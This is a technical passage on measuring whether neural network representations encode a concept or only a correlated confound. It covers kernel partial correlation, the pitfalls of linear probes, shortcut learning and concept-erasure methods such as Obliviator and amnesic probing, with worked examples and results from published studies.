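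A conditional score can be 0 even when R contains the concept, because R adds nothing if B already makes the concept fully readable. Conditional scores also remove only what probes in V can extract from B. With linear probes, for example, R gets all the credit for a concept it makes readable if B contains that concept only in a form the probes can't read. This is appropriate for measuring what the network has made easier to read, but it is a weakness when B is a measured confound whose influence should be removed completely. Kernel partial correlation avoids this weakness by conditioning on B without restricting the form of the relationship.

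## Telling an encoded concept from a correlated one

Suppose C is whether a film review is favourable, and A is whether it contains more positive words than negative ones. Half of the reviews are favourable. The words match the opinion in 90% of both favourable and unfavourable reviews, and the rest are sarcastic. Network 1 stores only A. Network 2 stores C, but with random errors in 10% of reviews, unrelated to the words.

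A probe is right 90% of the time on either network. Given the representation R, the probability that a review is favourable is 0.9 or 0.1, so η(C|R) is 0.64 for both. The joint distribution of R and C is the same for the two networks, so every other score that uses only R and C, including CKA and mutual information, is also equal.

Telling them apart also requires A. On the sarcastic reviews, network 1 always gets the opinion wrong, while network 2 gets it right 90% of the time.

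### Kernel partial correlation

The kernel partial correlation of Huang and colleagues measures how much of the uncertainty that A leaves about C is removed by R:

ρ²(C, R | A) = E[MMD²(P(C|A, R), P(C|A))] / E[MMD²(δ_C, P(C|A))].

Here δ_C is the distribution that puts all its weight on the input's actual label. The denominator is the kernel variance of C that remains once A is known, and the numerator is the part of it that R explains. For a yes/no concept the kernel cancels, as it does for η. If π(A) is the probability of the concept given A, and π(A, R) the probability given both, then

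ρ² = E[(π(A, R) − π(A))²] / E[π(A)(1 − π(A))].

For network 1, R only repeats A, so π(A, R) = π(A) and ρ² is 0. For network 2, consider the reviews with mostly positive words. (The others are a mirror image.)

1. Of these reviews, 90% are favourable, so the remaining variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
2. R indicates "favourable" in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, and 98.8% of those are favourable. In the other 18%, R and the words conflict. Both are equally reliable, so the probability is 50%.
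3. The variance that remains after R is 0.82 × 0.01205 + 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.0549.
4. R has therefore removed 1 − 0.0549/0.09 = 39% of the variance, and ρ² is 0.39.

Comparing accuracies would have missed this. The best guess is right in 90% of reviews, whether it uses the words alone or the words together with network 2's representation, R. Adding R improves only the probabilities.

In terms of average similarities between labels, the definition becomes

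ρ² = (s_AR − s_A) / (s_self − s_A),

where s_A is the average for two labels drawn for the same value of A, and s_AR the average for two labels drawn for the same A and R. Combining this with the corresponding formula for η gives an identity that holds for any kernel on C:

1 − η(C|A, R) = (1 − η(C|A)) · (1 − ρ²(C, R | A)).

In the example, the words explain 64% of the variance of C, so η(C|A) is 0.64. Adding network 2's representation R leaves 61% of the other 36% unexplained, which is 22% of the total, so η(C|A, R) is 0.78. The difference, 0.14, is R's contribution as a share of all the variance. Kernel partial correlation divides this by 0.36, the share the words leave unexplained.

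### What 0 and 1 mean

Huang and colleagues prove that when the kernel on C is characteristic and C is not already a function of A, ρ² is 0 if and only if C and R are conditionally independent given A, and 1 if and only if C is a function of A and R together. A score of 0 therefore means that R provides no information about C beyond what A provides.

As with η, a linear kernel can give a false 0 for ρ². Huang and colleagues' example amounts to C = A + R·U, where A, R and U are independent with mean 0, so R changes only how widely C spreads around A. If all the variables are jointly normal, a linear kernel can't give a false 0, and ρ² is then the classical squared partial correlation.

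A score of 1 doesn't mean that R encodes C. Imagine a network that stores only whether a review is sarcastic. Sarcasm is equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, so R alone is useless for predicting the opinion. But anyone who knows the words and whether the review is sarcastic knows the opinion, so ρ² is 1. It is therefore best to report η(C|R) alongside ρ², and also to swap the concept and the confound:

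| What R stores | η of C given R | ρ² for C, given A | ρ² for A, given C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words, A (network 1) | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |
| The opinion with 10% errors (network 2) | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0.78 | 0.39 | 1 |
| The opinion without errors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only whether the review is sarcastic | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows whether R contains any information about the words beyond what follows from the opinion. Network 2's representation contains none, even though one can guess the words from it with 82% accuracy.

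### Estimating ρ²

The nearest-neighbour estimator replaces the similarities with sample averages:

ρ̂² = (ŝ_AR − ŝ_A) / (ŝ_self − ŝ_A).

If A has only a few values, ŝ_A is the average similarity between the labels of inputs with the same A. ŝ_AR is the average similarity between each input's label and those of its nearest neighbours in R among inputs with the same A. In the example, two reviews with the same kind of words have the same label 82% of the time. For network 2, this rises to 89% if they also have the same representation, so the score is again (0.89 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.39.

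If A is numerical, such as the length of a text, Huang and colleagues use the nearest neighbours in A for ŝ_A and the nearest neighbours in the combined vector (A, R) for ŝ_AR. The estimate then depends heavily on how A is scaled. If R has 4,000 standardised coordinates and A adds one more, A contributes only 1/4,001 of the average squared distance, so neighbours in (A, R) will often differ in A. This can push the estimate far below 0. For example, if labels agree 82% of the time among neighbours in A but only 50% of the time among neighbours in (A, R), because R is mostly noise, the estimate is −1.8. Giving A more weight, or searching only among inputs with similar A, avoids this.

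The two averages also have different biases. ŝ_A is usually accurate because A is a single number, so its values have close neighbours. In a wide layer, ŝ_AR is usually too low, which makes ρ̂² too low as well. Huang and colleagues prove that the rate of convergence depends on the intrinsic dimension of A or of (A, R), whichever is larger. For hidden states, that is almost always (A, R).

The embedding estimator also has a conditional version. Let S_A = K̃_A(K̃_A + nεI)⁻¹ be the smoothing matrix for A, and S_AR the corresponding matrix for A and R together. The estimate is

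ρ̃² = tr(M L̃ M) / tr(N L̃ N), with M = S_AR − S_A and N = I − S_A.

It is never negative but can exceed 1, in which case Huang and colleagues suggest reporting 1.

### Limits of conditioning on a confound

**The layer may determine the concept.** If R determines C, then A and R together determine it too, so ρ² is 1 for every confound that leaves C uncertain. This is usually the case for a whole layer, as the previous section explained. The population value separates networks 1 and 2 only because they store so little. For a real layer, we have to rely on the estimate, which needs the same baselines as the estimate of η. The method works better for a single neuron, a small group of neurons or the output of a probe, where near neighbours are easy to find and the estimate shows what can be read from them at the resolution the sample allows.

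**The confound may determine the concept.** If every favourable review in the data has mostly positive words and every unfavourable one has mostly negative words, no variation in C is left to explain after accounting for A, so the denominator is 0 and ρ² is undefined. When A and C almost always agree, the estimate depends on very few inputs. If they agree in 99% of 1,000 reviews, only about ten reviews can separate them.

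**Conditioning on A does not control for other confounds.** If favourable reviews were also shorter, a network that stored length would still have a positive ρ² given the words. Conditioning on more confounds quickly reduces the data in each group. Ten yes/no confounds create 1,024 groups, so 10,000 inputs would leave fewer than ten per group on average.

**The confound's labels may contain errors.** Suppose the word count is wrong for a random 10% of reviews. Network 1 stores the true A, so it contains information that the faulty labels lack. Its ρ² rises from 0 to 0.39, the same score network 2 got with perfect labels. An error rate of 1% gives network 1 a score of 0.07, and 5% gives 0.25. A small positive ρ² is therefore weak evidence that a network encodes the concept unless the labels of A are very accurate.

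**The "confound" may be part of the concept.** Insults often make a text hostile. If A is whether a text contains an insult, then recognising insults doesn't raise a network's ρ² for hostility. Whether it should depends on what the researcher means by hostility, which isn't a statistical question.

### Testing for conditional independence

When A has two values, the permutation test for η also works for ρ², as long as one shuffles labels only among inputs with the same value of A.

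No such general test exists when A is continuous. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that if a test keeps its false-positive rate below a chosen level for every conditionally independent distribution, it has no power against any alternative. This means its chance of detecting a real dependence is no higher than its false-positive rate. Fröhlich, Kostić and colleagues (2026) explain the theorem in *Toward Scalable and Valid Conditional Independence Testing with Spectral Representations*.

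The reason is that a continuous confound can contain information about C in its fine detail. Suppose A is the average positivity of a review's words, and we change its tenth decimal place to an odd digit for favourable reviews and an even digit for the rest. The data look the same, but A now determines C, so R can't add any information about C. No finite sample can rule out that the original A already had a pattern like this.

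So every test with a continuous A needs an assumption. Fröhlich and colleagues describe several approaches:

- Kernel tests such as KCIT predict each variable from the confound, and they are valid if the predictions are accurate enough.
- Local permutation tests shuffle labels among inputs with similar A. They assume that the distribution of C and R changes smoothly with A.
- "Model-X" tests assume that the distribution of one variable given the confound is known, at least approximately.

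The last of these suits concepts well, because a yes/no label is much easier to model than a hidden state. One estimates the probability of the concept for each value of A, draws artificial labels with those probabilities, and compares the real ρ̂² with the values computed from the artificial labels. A poor model of C given A can still produce false positives.

Fröhlich and colleagues propose a test that trains neural networks to find the features in which conditional dependence is strongest. It is meant for large datasets on which classical kernel tests are slow, and its error rate is correct in the limit of large samples if the networks learn these features well enough. The test gives a yes-or-no decision about dependence, so it doesn't replace a score between 0 and 1.

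### Partial distance correlation

Kernel partial correlation appears to be untried on hidden states. Its closest relative with a published use there is partial distance correlation, which Zhen, Meng and colleagues, in *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning*, applied to image classifiers. It starts from the centred matrices of distances between inputs in C, in R and in A. It subtracts from the matrices for C and R the multiple of A's matrix that fits each best, and takes the cosine of the angle between the remainders. If D is the squared distance correlation of two variables, this amounts to

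D(C, R; A) = (D_CR − D_CA·D_RA) / √((1 − D_CA²)(1 − D_RA²)).

For network 2, D_CR and D_CA are both 0.64 and D_RA is 0.41, so the result is 0.54. For network 1, nothing remains of R after the subtraction, and the score is 0 by convention.

Partial distance correlation is correct in this example, but it can be wrong in either direction, because subtracting a multiple of a distance matrix is not the same as conditioning on A. Suppose, in the earlier three-point example, that A is a text's tone, which is equally often −1 (hostile), 0 (neutral) or 1 (friendly). R stores only whether the tone is neutral, and C is the label "emotional" with 10% random errors. R is a function of A, so it adds no information about C once A is known, and ρ² is 0. But partial distance correlation is 0.59, because hostile and friendly texts are far apart in A and identical in R, so no multiple of A's distances can account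 for R's.

The network that stores only sarcasm shows the opposite error. Its representation is independent of the opinion and of the words, each considered alone, so partial distance correlation is 0, even though A and R together determine C.

Zhen and colleagues used the measure to ask what one network has learned that another has not. They took the features just before the final layer of several classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As the concept, they used embeddings of the class names from the language model BERT, so that "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "airplane". For each pair of networks, they treated one network's features as the confound for the other:

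| Network | Other network | Score of the network | Score of the other | Network, given the other | Other, given the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (a vision transformer) | ResNet 18 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| ViT | ResNet 50 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| ResNet 152 | ResNet 50 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.003 | 0.030 |

Little of ResNet 18's relationship with the class names remains after accounting for ViT. ResNet 152 also adds almost nothing to ResNet 50, although ResNet 152 is the more accurate classifier. All the scores are low, but a low distance correlation doesn't show that the networks lack the information. The differences between the scores reflect how closely each network's geometry resembles that of BERT's embeddings.

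### Probes that read the confound

Several studies show that probes pick up confounds. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can do so even when the concept's features suffice for perfect accuracy. They assume that the representation stores the concept and the confound in separate coordinates, and that training chooses the linear boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest inputs. If the confound correctly predicts the label for the inputs nearest to the boundary that uses only the concept's features, the trained probe will give the confound some weight.

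A small example shows why. Give every input one coordinate for the concept and one for the confound:

- Borderline inputs are at (1, 1) if the concept is present and (−1, −1) if it is absent.
- Clear cases have a concept coordinate of 2 or −2, with a confound coordinate of 1 or −1 in every combination.

A probe that uses only the concept coordinate classifies everything correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that also gives the confound half as much weight as the concept is just as accurate and has a margin of 3/√5, or about 1.34. That is the largest possible margin, so training converges to the probe that uses both.

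Here η(C|R) and ρ² are both correctly 1, because the representation determines the concept. The probe's direction is wrong. A high score for a layer therefore doesn't show that a probe trained on it has the right direction, and a probe with the wrong direction isn't evidence that the layer lacks the concept.

Kumar and colleagues also trained a network to hide a concept from a probe. The task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". The probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the rate at which the task and concept labels agreed. They explain that this would be expected even if every trace of the concept were gone, because the features for the main task would still predict it. As with network 1, an agreement rate of 90% guarantees a probe 90% accuracy and η = 0.64 even if the network doesn't encode the concept.

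Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes to detect objects without using any images of those objects. They used a late layer of the image classifier ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object, such as cars and dogs. For each object, they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected images that this probe wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the object. On new, balanced test images, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the second probes 74%.

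The directions of the two probes were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms. But the similarity between the two probes is partly a result of the method, because the first probe selected the false positives. A second probe trained to recognise them will point in a similar direction whether the first relied on the background or on features of the object itself. The experiment shows that a probe can reach high accuracy without examples of the concept, but it is less conclusive about how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious features.

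A second experiment addresses this more directly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that didn't contain the object:

| Probe | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83% | 55% |
| Ordinary, ignoring position in the image | 85% | 57% |
| Trained on object outlines | 63% | 59% |
| Trained on object outlines, ignoring position | 73% | 61% |

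Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary probes lost most of their advantage over guessing. Some of the drop may be because pasted images look unnatural, but the probes trained on object outlines had the same disadvantage and lost much less.

The unconditional score would not have exposed the misaligned probes. Both kinds of probe read the same activations, so η(C|R) for the layer is the same. We can also compute η from a probe's output alone. On balanced data, an accuracy of *a* guarantees a score of at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.38 for 81% and 0.23 for 74%, but these bounds add no information beyond the accuracies. We could use ρ² to test for a specific confound by setting A to that confound. The dataset also labels buildings, so we could check whether the output of the "car" probe still predicts cars among images that all contain buildings. We could not do this for roads, parked bicycles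 or anything else without a label.

### Shortcuts that form during training

In these studies, the network was fixed, so only the probe could learn the confound, but a network can also learn one as a shortcut. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data with shortcuts of known strength. In film-review sentences, one shortcut was letter case, with negative examples in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Another was a prefix, "Speaker 1:" for positive examples and "Speaker 2:" for negative ones. A third, more natural shortcut came from a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the label tended to vary with how many words the two sentences shared.

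Llama's accuracy on normal text was 93.2% without the capitalisation shortcut and 49.0% when 99% of training examples followed it. Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. The speaker labels lowered accuracy less, and Gemma reached 84.2%, although probes could decode the labels almost perfectly. A shortcut's presence in the representation therefore didn't determine how much it lowered accuracy.

Singh proposes a different indicator, the absolute cosine between the weights of a probe for the label and those of a probe for the shortcut. In runs with more training data, the cosine at the end of training on capitalisation was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma, but it was below 0.01 for the speaker labels. The difference was less clear in other runs, where the cosine during training ranged from about 0.08 to 0.15 for the speaker labels, which Singh treats as harmless, and from about 0.06 to 0.15 for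 the shared-words shortcut, which Singh treats as harmful. A training penalty on the overlap raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four combinations of model and harmful shortcut, which is a striking coincidence and a reason to wait for a replication.

Neither η nor ρ² depends on the direction of a probe's weights, so they would not have measured this overlap. They could have been used to determine whether sentiment became less prominent in the representation or the classifier merely stopped relying on it, which accuracy alone cannot distinguish. This would require tracking the estimates for sentiment and capitalisation through training, on sentences in which the two vary independently. If the estimate for sentiment stayed high while accuracy collapsed, the problem would be in how the classifier used the representation, though confirming this would take an intervention.

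### When the concept and the confound coincide

Some datasets make it impossible to tell an encoded concept from a correlated one. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the language model Qwen3-14B represents deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation) differently. Like earlier studies, it took each kind of reasoning from a different benchmark, with 250 questions from each. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. It would have identified the benchmark equally well, because sorting the questions by benchmark gives the same three groups.

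They then used regression to subtract from the activations whatever they could predict from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, roughly chance for three classes, and they concluded that question format explained the entire separation.

But this drop would have occurred whatever the network had stored. Because each kind of reasoning comes from its own benchmark, subtracting the effect of the benchmark gives all three classes the same average activation, and a logistic regression learns nothing from classes with identical averages. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also remove genuine signal. The data are compatible with the network representing reasoning, format, or both.

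ρ² is undefined when A is the benchmark, as it should be, and defined but uninformative when A is only the number of options. The abductive questions had two options and the others four, so the number of options alone gives η = 0.5 with an equality kernel. It should also let a classifier get 67% right, though Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3%. Among the four-option questions, a probe still separated the other two benchmarks almost perfectly, so ρ² must be close to 1. This shows that the layer distinguishes those benchmarks by something other than the number of options, but that could be vocabulary or subject matter.

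Their other evidence doesn't have this flaw. They compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds. The closest description was the expected one in 42.5% of cases, against 33.3% by chance. If the descriptions capture the differences, this suggests the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks.

### Varying the concept and the confound independently

The remedy is to collect data in which every combination of concept and confound is equally common. The unconditional score can then separate the two networks by itself. The table shows how the scores change with the share of reviews in which the words match the opinion:

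| Words match opinion | η, network 1 | η, network 2 | ρ², network 1 | ρ², network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.64 | Undefined | Undefined |

At 99%, the network that ignores the opinion has a much higher η than the other network. In the last column, ρ² for an unchanged network also falls as the confound becomes a better predictor, so scores from datasets with different correlations aren't comparable.

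If the concept and the confound sometimes disagree, subsampling is enough to separate them. Out of 10,000 reviews with 90% agreement, one would keep the 1,000 in which the words and the opinion conflict and a random 1,000 of the others, balanced so that each combination has 500. This discards 80% of the data but raises the share of informative reviews, those in which the two conflict, from 10% to 50%. Kumar and colleagues instead train a "clean" probe only on inputs that share one value of the confound.

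If the concept and its correlate always agree in the data, someone has to create new inputs to tell them apart. Kumar and colleagues recommend counterfactual examples, in which a person or a rule changes only one property of a text. Sahoo and colleagues call for benchmarks that pose all three kinds of reasoning in the same format, or for comparing kinds of reasoning within a single benchmark.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* applies this idea to the claim that language models represent whether someone is testing them. Benchmark questions usually have a recognisable structure, so a probe for "this is a test" may only detect that structure. The study crossed test status with format in a two-by-two design and rewrote prompts to separate them further. The linear probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and failed to generalise to free-form prompts.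 The separation was only partial, so the result is evidence against those probes but doesn't prove that the models lack such a representation.

Rewriting can introduce new confounds. If people write all the sarcastic reviews for an experiment while the others come from a website, a review's source correlates with whether it is sarcastic. Having the same people write reviews for all four combinations of wording and opinion avoids this.

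## Checking a score by removing the concept

Researchers can test how reliable a low dependence score is by changing a representation until its score with a concept is near 0, then training new classifiers to predict the concept from the changed representation. If any classifier still predicts the concept, the score missed some of the dependence. Changing a representation so that a concept becomes unpredictable is called concept erasure. Most researchers who work on it want to keep attributes such as gender out of a model's decisions, but their results also show how far to trust an HSIC near 0.

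### Why linear erasure leaves traces

A common linear method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe for the concept and removes the directions that the probe uses. It then trains another probe on what is left, and continues until no linear probe beats guessing. This does not prevent a nonlinear classifier from detecting the concept. In the three-point example, where a text is emotional if R is −1 or 1 but not if R is 0, linear probes already do no better than guessing, so the procedure would stop before removing anything, even though R determines the concept.

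Removing a concept linearly can leave nonlinear traces of it in real representations. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) removed gender linearly from GloVe word vectors and BERT representations, but a classifier with a nonlinear kernel could still predict gender with over 99% accuracy.

To fix this, they carried out the linear erasure inside a kernel's feature space. They optimised the direction to remove against a classifier trained on what remained, then trained a small network to reproduce the change in the original space. This worked against classifiers with the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender.

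This happens even though the mean embedding of a characteristic kernel determines the whole distribution. In the three-point example, suppose we use a Gaussian kernel with feature map φ. The average feature vector is φ(0) for the unemotional texts and the midpoint of φ(−1) and φ(1) for the emotional ones. If we remove the direction between these two averages, φ(0) moves onto the midpoint, while φ(−1) and φ(1) stay as far apart as before. The three kinds of text are now evenly spaced along a line with the unemotional ones in the middle, as they were before we applied the feature map. No linear classifier in the feature space can now detect the concept, but one further nonlinear step recovers it completely.

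A characteristic kernel guarantees independence only if the group averages of φ applied to the erased representation are equal. Here the group averages of a projection of φ(R) are equal, which is a weaker condition.

### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, therefore minimise the HSIC between the concept and the erased representation itself. Their method, Obliviator, also tries to keep other information, such as the label Y of a task for which the representation should remain useful. It works in rounds, starting from R₁ = R:

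1. **Train an encoder.** A small network with one hidden layer turns the current representation Rᵢ into a code Z. Training minimises HSIC(Z, C) − a·HSIC(Z, R) − b·HSIC(Z, Rᵢ) − c·HSIC(Z, Y), where a, b and c are fixed weights. The first term removes the concept and the others preserve information. If there are no task labels, the last term drops out.
2. **Solve an eigenvalue problem.** Consider the functions of Z in a kernel's feature space that have zero covariance with every function of C. Among these, find the ones that covary most strongly with functions of Rᵢ, R and Y. They correspond to the leading eigenvectors of a matrix.
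3. **Start the next round.** The values of these functions form the new representation Rᵢ₊₁. The rounds continue until probes for the concept are close to guessing.

The second step, which alone would be another linear erasure in feature space, is meant to make the remaining information more prominent. HSIC adds up many patterns of dependence, so an encoder that minimises the total tends to sacrifice the weaker ones. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without the alternation, accuracy for both gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off before erasure was complete.

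They tested the method on three datasets. Bias in Bios contains short biographies. The task is to predict which of 28 professions a person has, and the concept to remove is gender. The other two datasets contain tweets. The task is to predict sentiment in one and whether the tweet mentions another user in the other. The concept to remove in both is race, although the labels record dialect. The representations came from BERT, GPT-2, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and for one experiment from DeepMoji, an older model trained to predict emojis.

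To check whether any information about the concept remained, Akbari and colleagues trained classifiers to predict it: support vector machines with Gaussian kernels at seven settings, and a network with two hidden layers from three random starts. They used only the highest of the ten accuracies. Obliviator brought this accuracy close to the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. With fine-tuned BERT representations and task labels, the best competing method stayed 12 to 14 percentage points above that rate, depending on the dataset.

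The results depended heavily on the choice of classifiers. In one experiment with a deeper encoder and no alternation, the neural probes performed at chance while a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. The neural probes had failed to learn information that was present, and they matched the support vector machine once Akbari and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions.

Erasure also becomes more costly when the concept goes together with the task. Akbari and colleagues varied how often one dialect occurred with happy tweets and the other with sad ones, then removed race from DeepMoji representations until probes were right 55% of the time:

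| Dialect matches sentiment | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

They attribute the trend to a biased estimate of HSIC in skewed samples. But some accuracy would be lost even with a perfect estimate. If the sentiment and dialect labels are each balanced and match in 80% of tweets, a prediction independent of dialect can agree with the sentiment label in at most 70%.

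### HSIC and mutual information agree only at 0

Obliviator uses HSIC both to remove one kind of information and to preserve another. Simai and colleagues accept using it for removal but not for preservation. With characteristic kernels, HSIC and mutual information are both 0 only when the variables are independent, but a higher HSIC does not necessarily mean more information.

The proof takes two dependent pairs of variables with different mutual information, such as two normal pairs with different correlations. Multiplying the second variable of a pair by an ever smaller positive constant leaves the pair's mutual information unchanged, but HSIC with a fixed Gaussian kernel falls continuously to 0, so one can choose constants that give both pairs the same HSIC.

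With σ = 1 on both variables, for instance:

| Correlation | Second variable multiplied by | HSIC | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.21 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.011 | 1.20 bits |

So HSIC does not determine mutual information, and an encoder that maximises HSIC may produce codes that suit the kernel over codes that keep more information. Obliviator normalises its codes, which rules out this rescaling. Simai and colleagues reply that maximising HSIC would match maximising mutual information only if normalisation went further and gave the codes roughly equal variance in every direction.

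### Reconstructing everything except the concept

Their alternative is an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses its input and rebuilds it. The encoder turns R into a code Z, and the decoder rebuilds R from Z and the concept's label. Training minimises

E‖R − d(Z, C)‖² + λ·HSIC(Z, C),

where d is the decoder and λ sets the strength of erasure. Because the decoder receives C separately, Z can leave it out at no cost to the reconstruction.

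The theory assumes that R = f(U, C), where U is all the remaining content, f never gives two different pairs the same representation, and U is independent of C. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of C, then Z keeps as much information about R as any code computed from R and independent of C can. They state the result for discrete variables, with H for entropy and I for mutual information:

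1. Z depends only on R, so I(R; Z) = I(R, C; Z).
2. This splits into I(C; Z) + I(R; Z | C), and the first part is 0 because Z and C are independent.
3. The second part equals H(R | C) − H(R | Z, C). The subtracted term is never negative, and it is 0 if Z and C together determine R. The code therefore reaches the maximum, H(R | C).
4. For a fixed C, U and R determine each other. Since U is independent of C, the maximum equals H(U).

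The theorem assumes that C has been erased and proves only that nothing else is lost. Experiments are needed to test whether a trained code is independent of C.

The assumption about U is also doubtful for real text. Professions are not equally common among men and women, so a code that preserved profession perfectly would reveal something about gender. Simai and colleagues simulated this kind of conflict. U consisted of three independent normal variables, and C had four equally common classes whose dependence on the first variable ranged from none to complete. Probes could predict C from the code only at about the chance rate of 25%, however strong the dependence. The other two variables could still be recovered almost perfectly. The first became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew, although most of it could still be recovered when the dependence was moderate.

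On Bias in Bios, the autoencoder kept more information about profession than Obliviator at similar levels of erasure, without using profession labels:

| Representations | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
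| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.7% accuracy, and profession accuracy for BERT was about 80% before erasure. For each setting, Simai and colleagues report the run with the best trade-off among five, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

### What an HSIC near 0 leaves open

Simai and colleagues also tested directly whether their codes were independent of the concept, using permutation tests of HSIC at the 5% level on 20 separate samples of held-out tweets. If the codes were independent, about one test in 20 would reject independence, whatever the sample size.

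| Dataset | Representation | Rejections, 1,000 tweets | Rejections, 2,000 tweets | Rejections, 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | BERT before erasure | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mention | Autoencoder code | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Sentiment | BERT before erasure | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sentiment | Autoencoder code | 0 | 4 | 10 |

With only 1,000 tweets, the erasure would have looked complete. The larger samples show that some dependence remains, although erasure reduced HSIC at least 84-fold on the mention data and 67-fold on the sentiment data. Classifiers also detected some remaining dependence. On the mention data, where the majority rate is 50.1%, a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the dialect 57.3% of the time. By the bound for balanced labels from the previous section, this accuracy implies that η is at least 0.02.

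More data does not help much if the kernel is too wide. Suppose the code is a single standard normal number z, and the probability of the concept is (1 + cos 6z)/2, so that it rises and falls about once per unit of z. The best classifier is right 82% of the time, and η is 0.5. With a linear kernel on the label and a Gaussian kernel on z, HSIC is

- 0.007 for σ = 0.1
- 0.0000004 for σ = 1.

With 10,000 inputs and σ = 1, the standard estimate of HSIC would average about 0.00001 even if the variables were independent. That is over twenty times the true value here, so the dependence would go unnoticed.

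Training makes such arrangements more likely than chance alone would, because an encoder that minimises HSIC at one bandwidth can lower the score either by removing the concept or by moving it into detail too fine for the kernel to detect. Akbari and colleagues warn that too much initial training without the erasure term can produce codes too complex for smooth functions to control, but Obliviator gave similar results over a broad range of bandwidths. It is still sensible to test a finished code at several bandwidths, including ones much narrower than those used in training.

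To save memory, both methods also approximate the Gaussian kernel with random features, between 1,500 and 6,000 in Obliviator and 16,384 in the autoencoder. A kernel with finitely many features cannot be characteristic on real vectors, so even an HSIC of exactly 0 during training would not prove independence. In practice the approximation seems to do little harm. When Simai and colleagues trained with the exact kernel, the difference between task accuracy and concept accuracy changed by less than two points at matched settings.

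If the encoder gives every text its own code, the population value of η(C|Z) is still 1 for any concept that the text determines, just as it is for a network's layers. The training objective doesn't force any two texts to have exactly the same code. An HSIC near 0 then means that texts with and without the concept are thoroughly mixed at the scale of the kernel. This mixing is enough to defeat many classifiers, but only exact collisions between codes or added noise would bring η down to 0.

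### Removal as evidence of use

Erasing a concept can change a network's output even if the network doesn't use the concept, because erasure also removes anything correlated with it. Network 1 from the previous section stores only whether a review has mostly positive words, which matches the review's opinion 90% of the time. Making this representation independent of the opinion requires deleting everything it contains. Any output that relied on the words will then change, which will look like evidence that the network uses the opinion.

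A conditional form of erasure would avoid this error by removing only the information R contains about the opinion within each group of reviews that have the same kind of words. Network 1's representation is constant within each group, so there would be nothing to remove and the output would stay the same. Like kernel partial correlation, this method requires labels for the confound.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did the classic experiment of this kind on BERT. They removed grammatical properties from its last layer with iterative nullspace projection and measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's layer has 768 dimensions, and its accuracy was 94% before any removal:

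| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
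| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the majority rate of about 59%, but removing the boundary information did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Alternatively, the linear erasure may have left a nonlinear trace.

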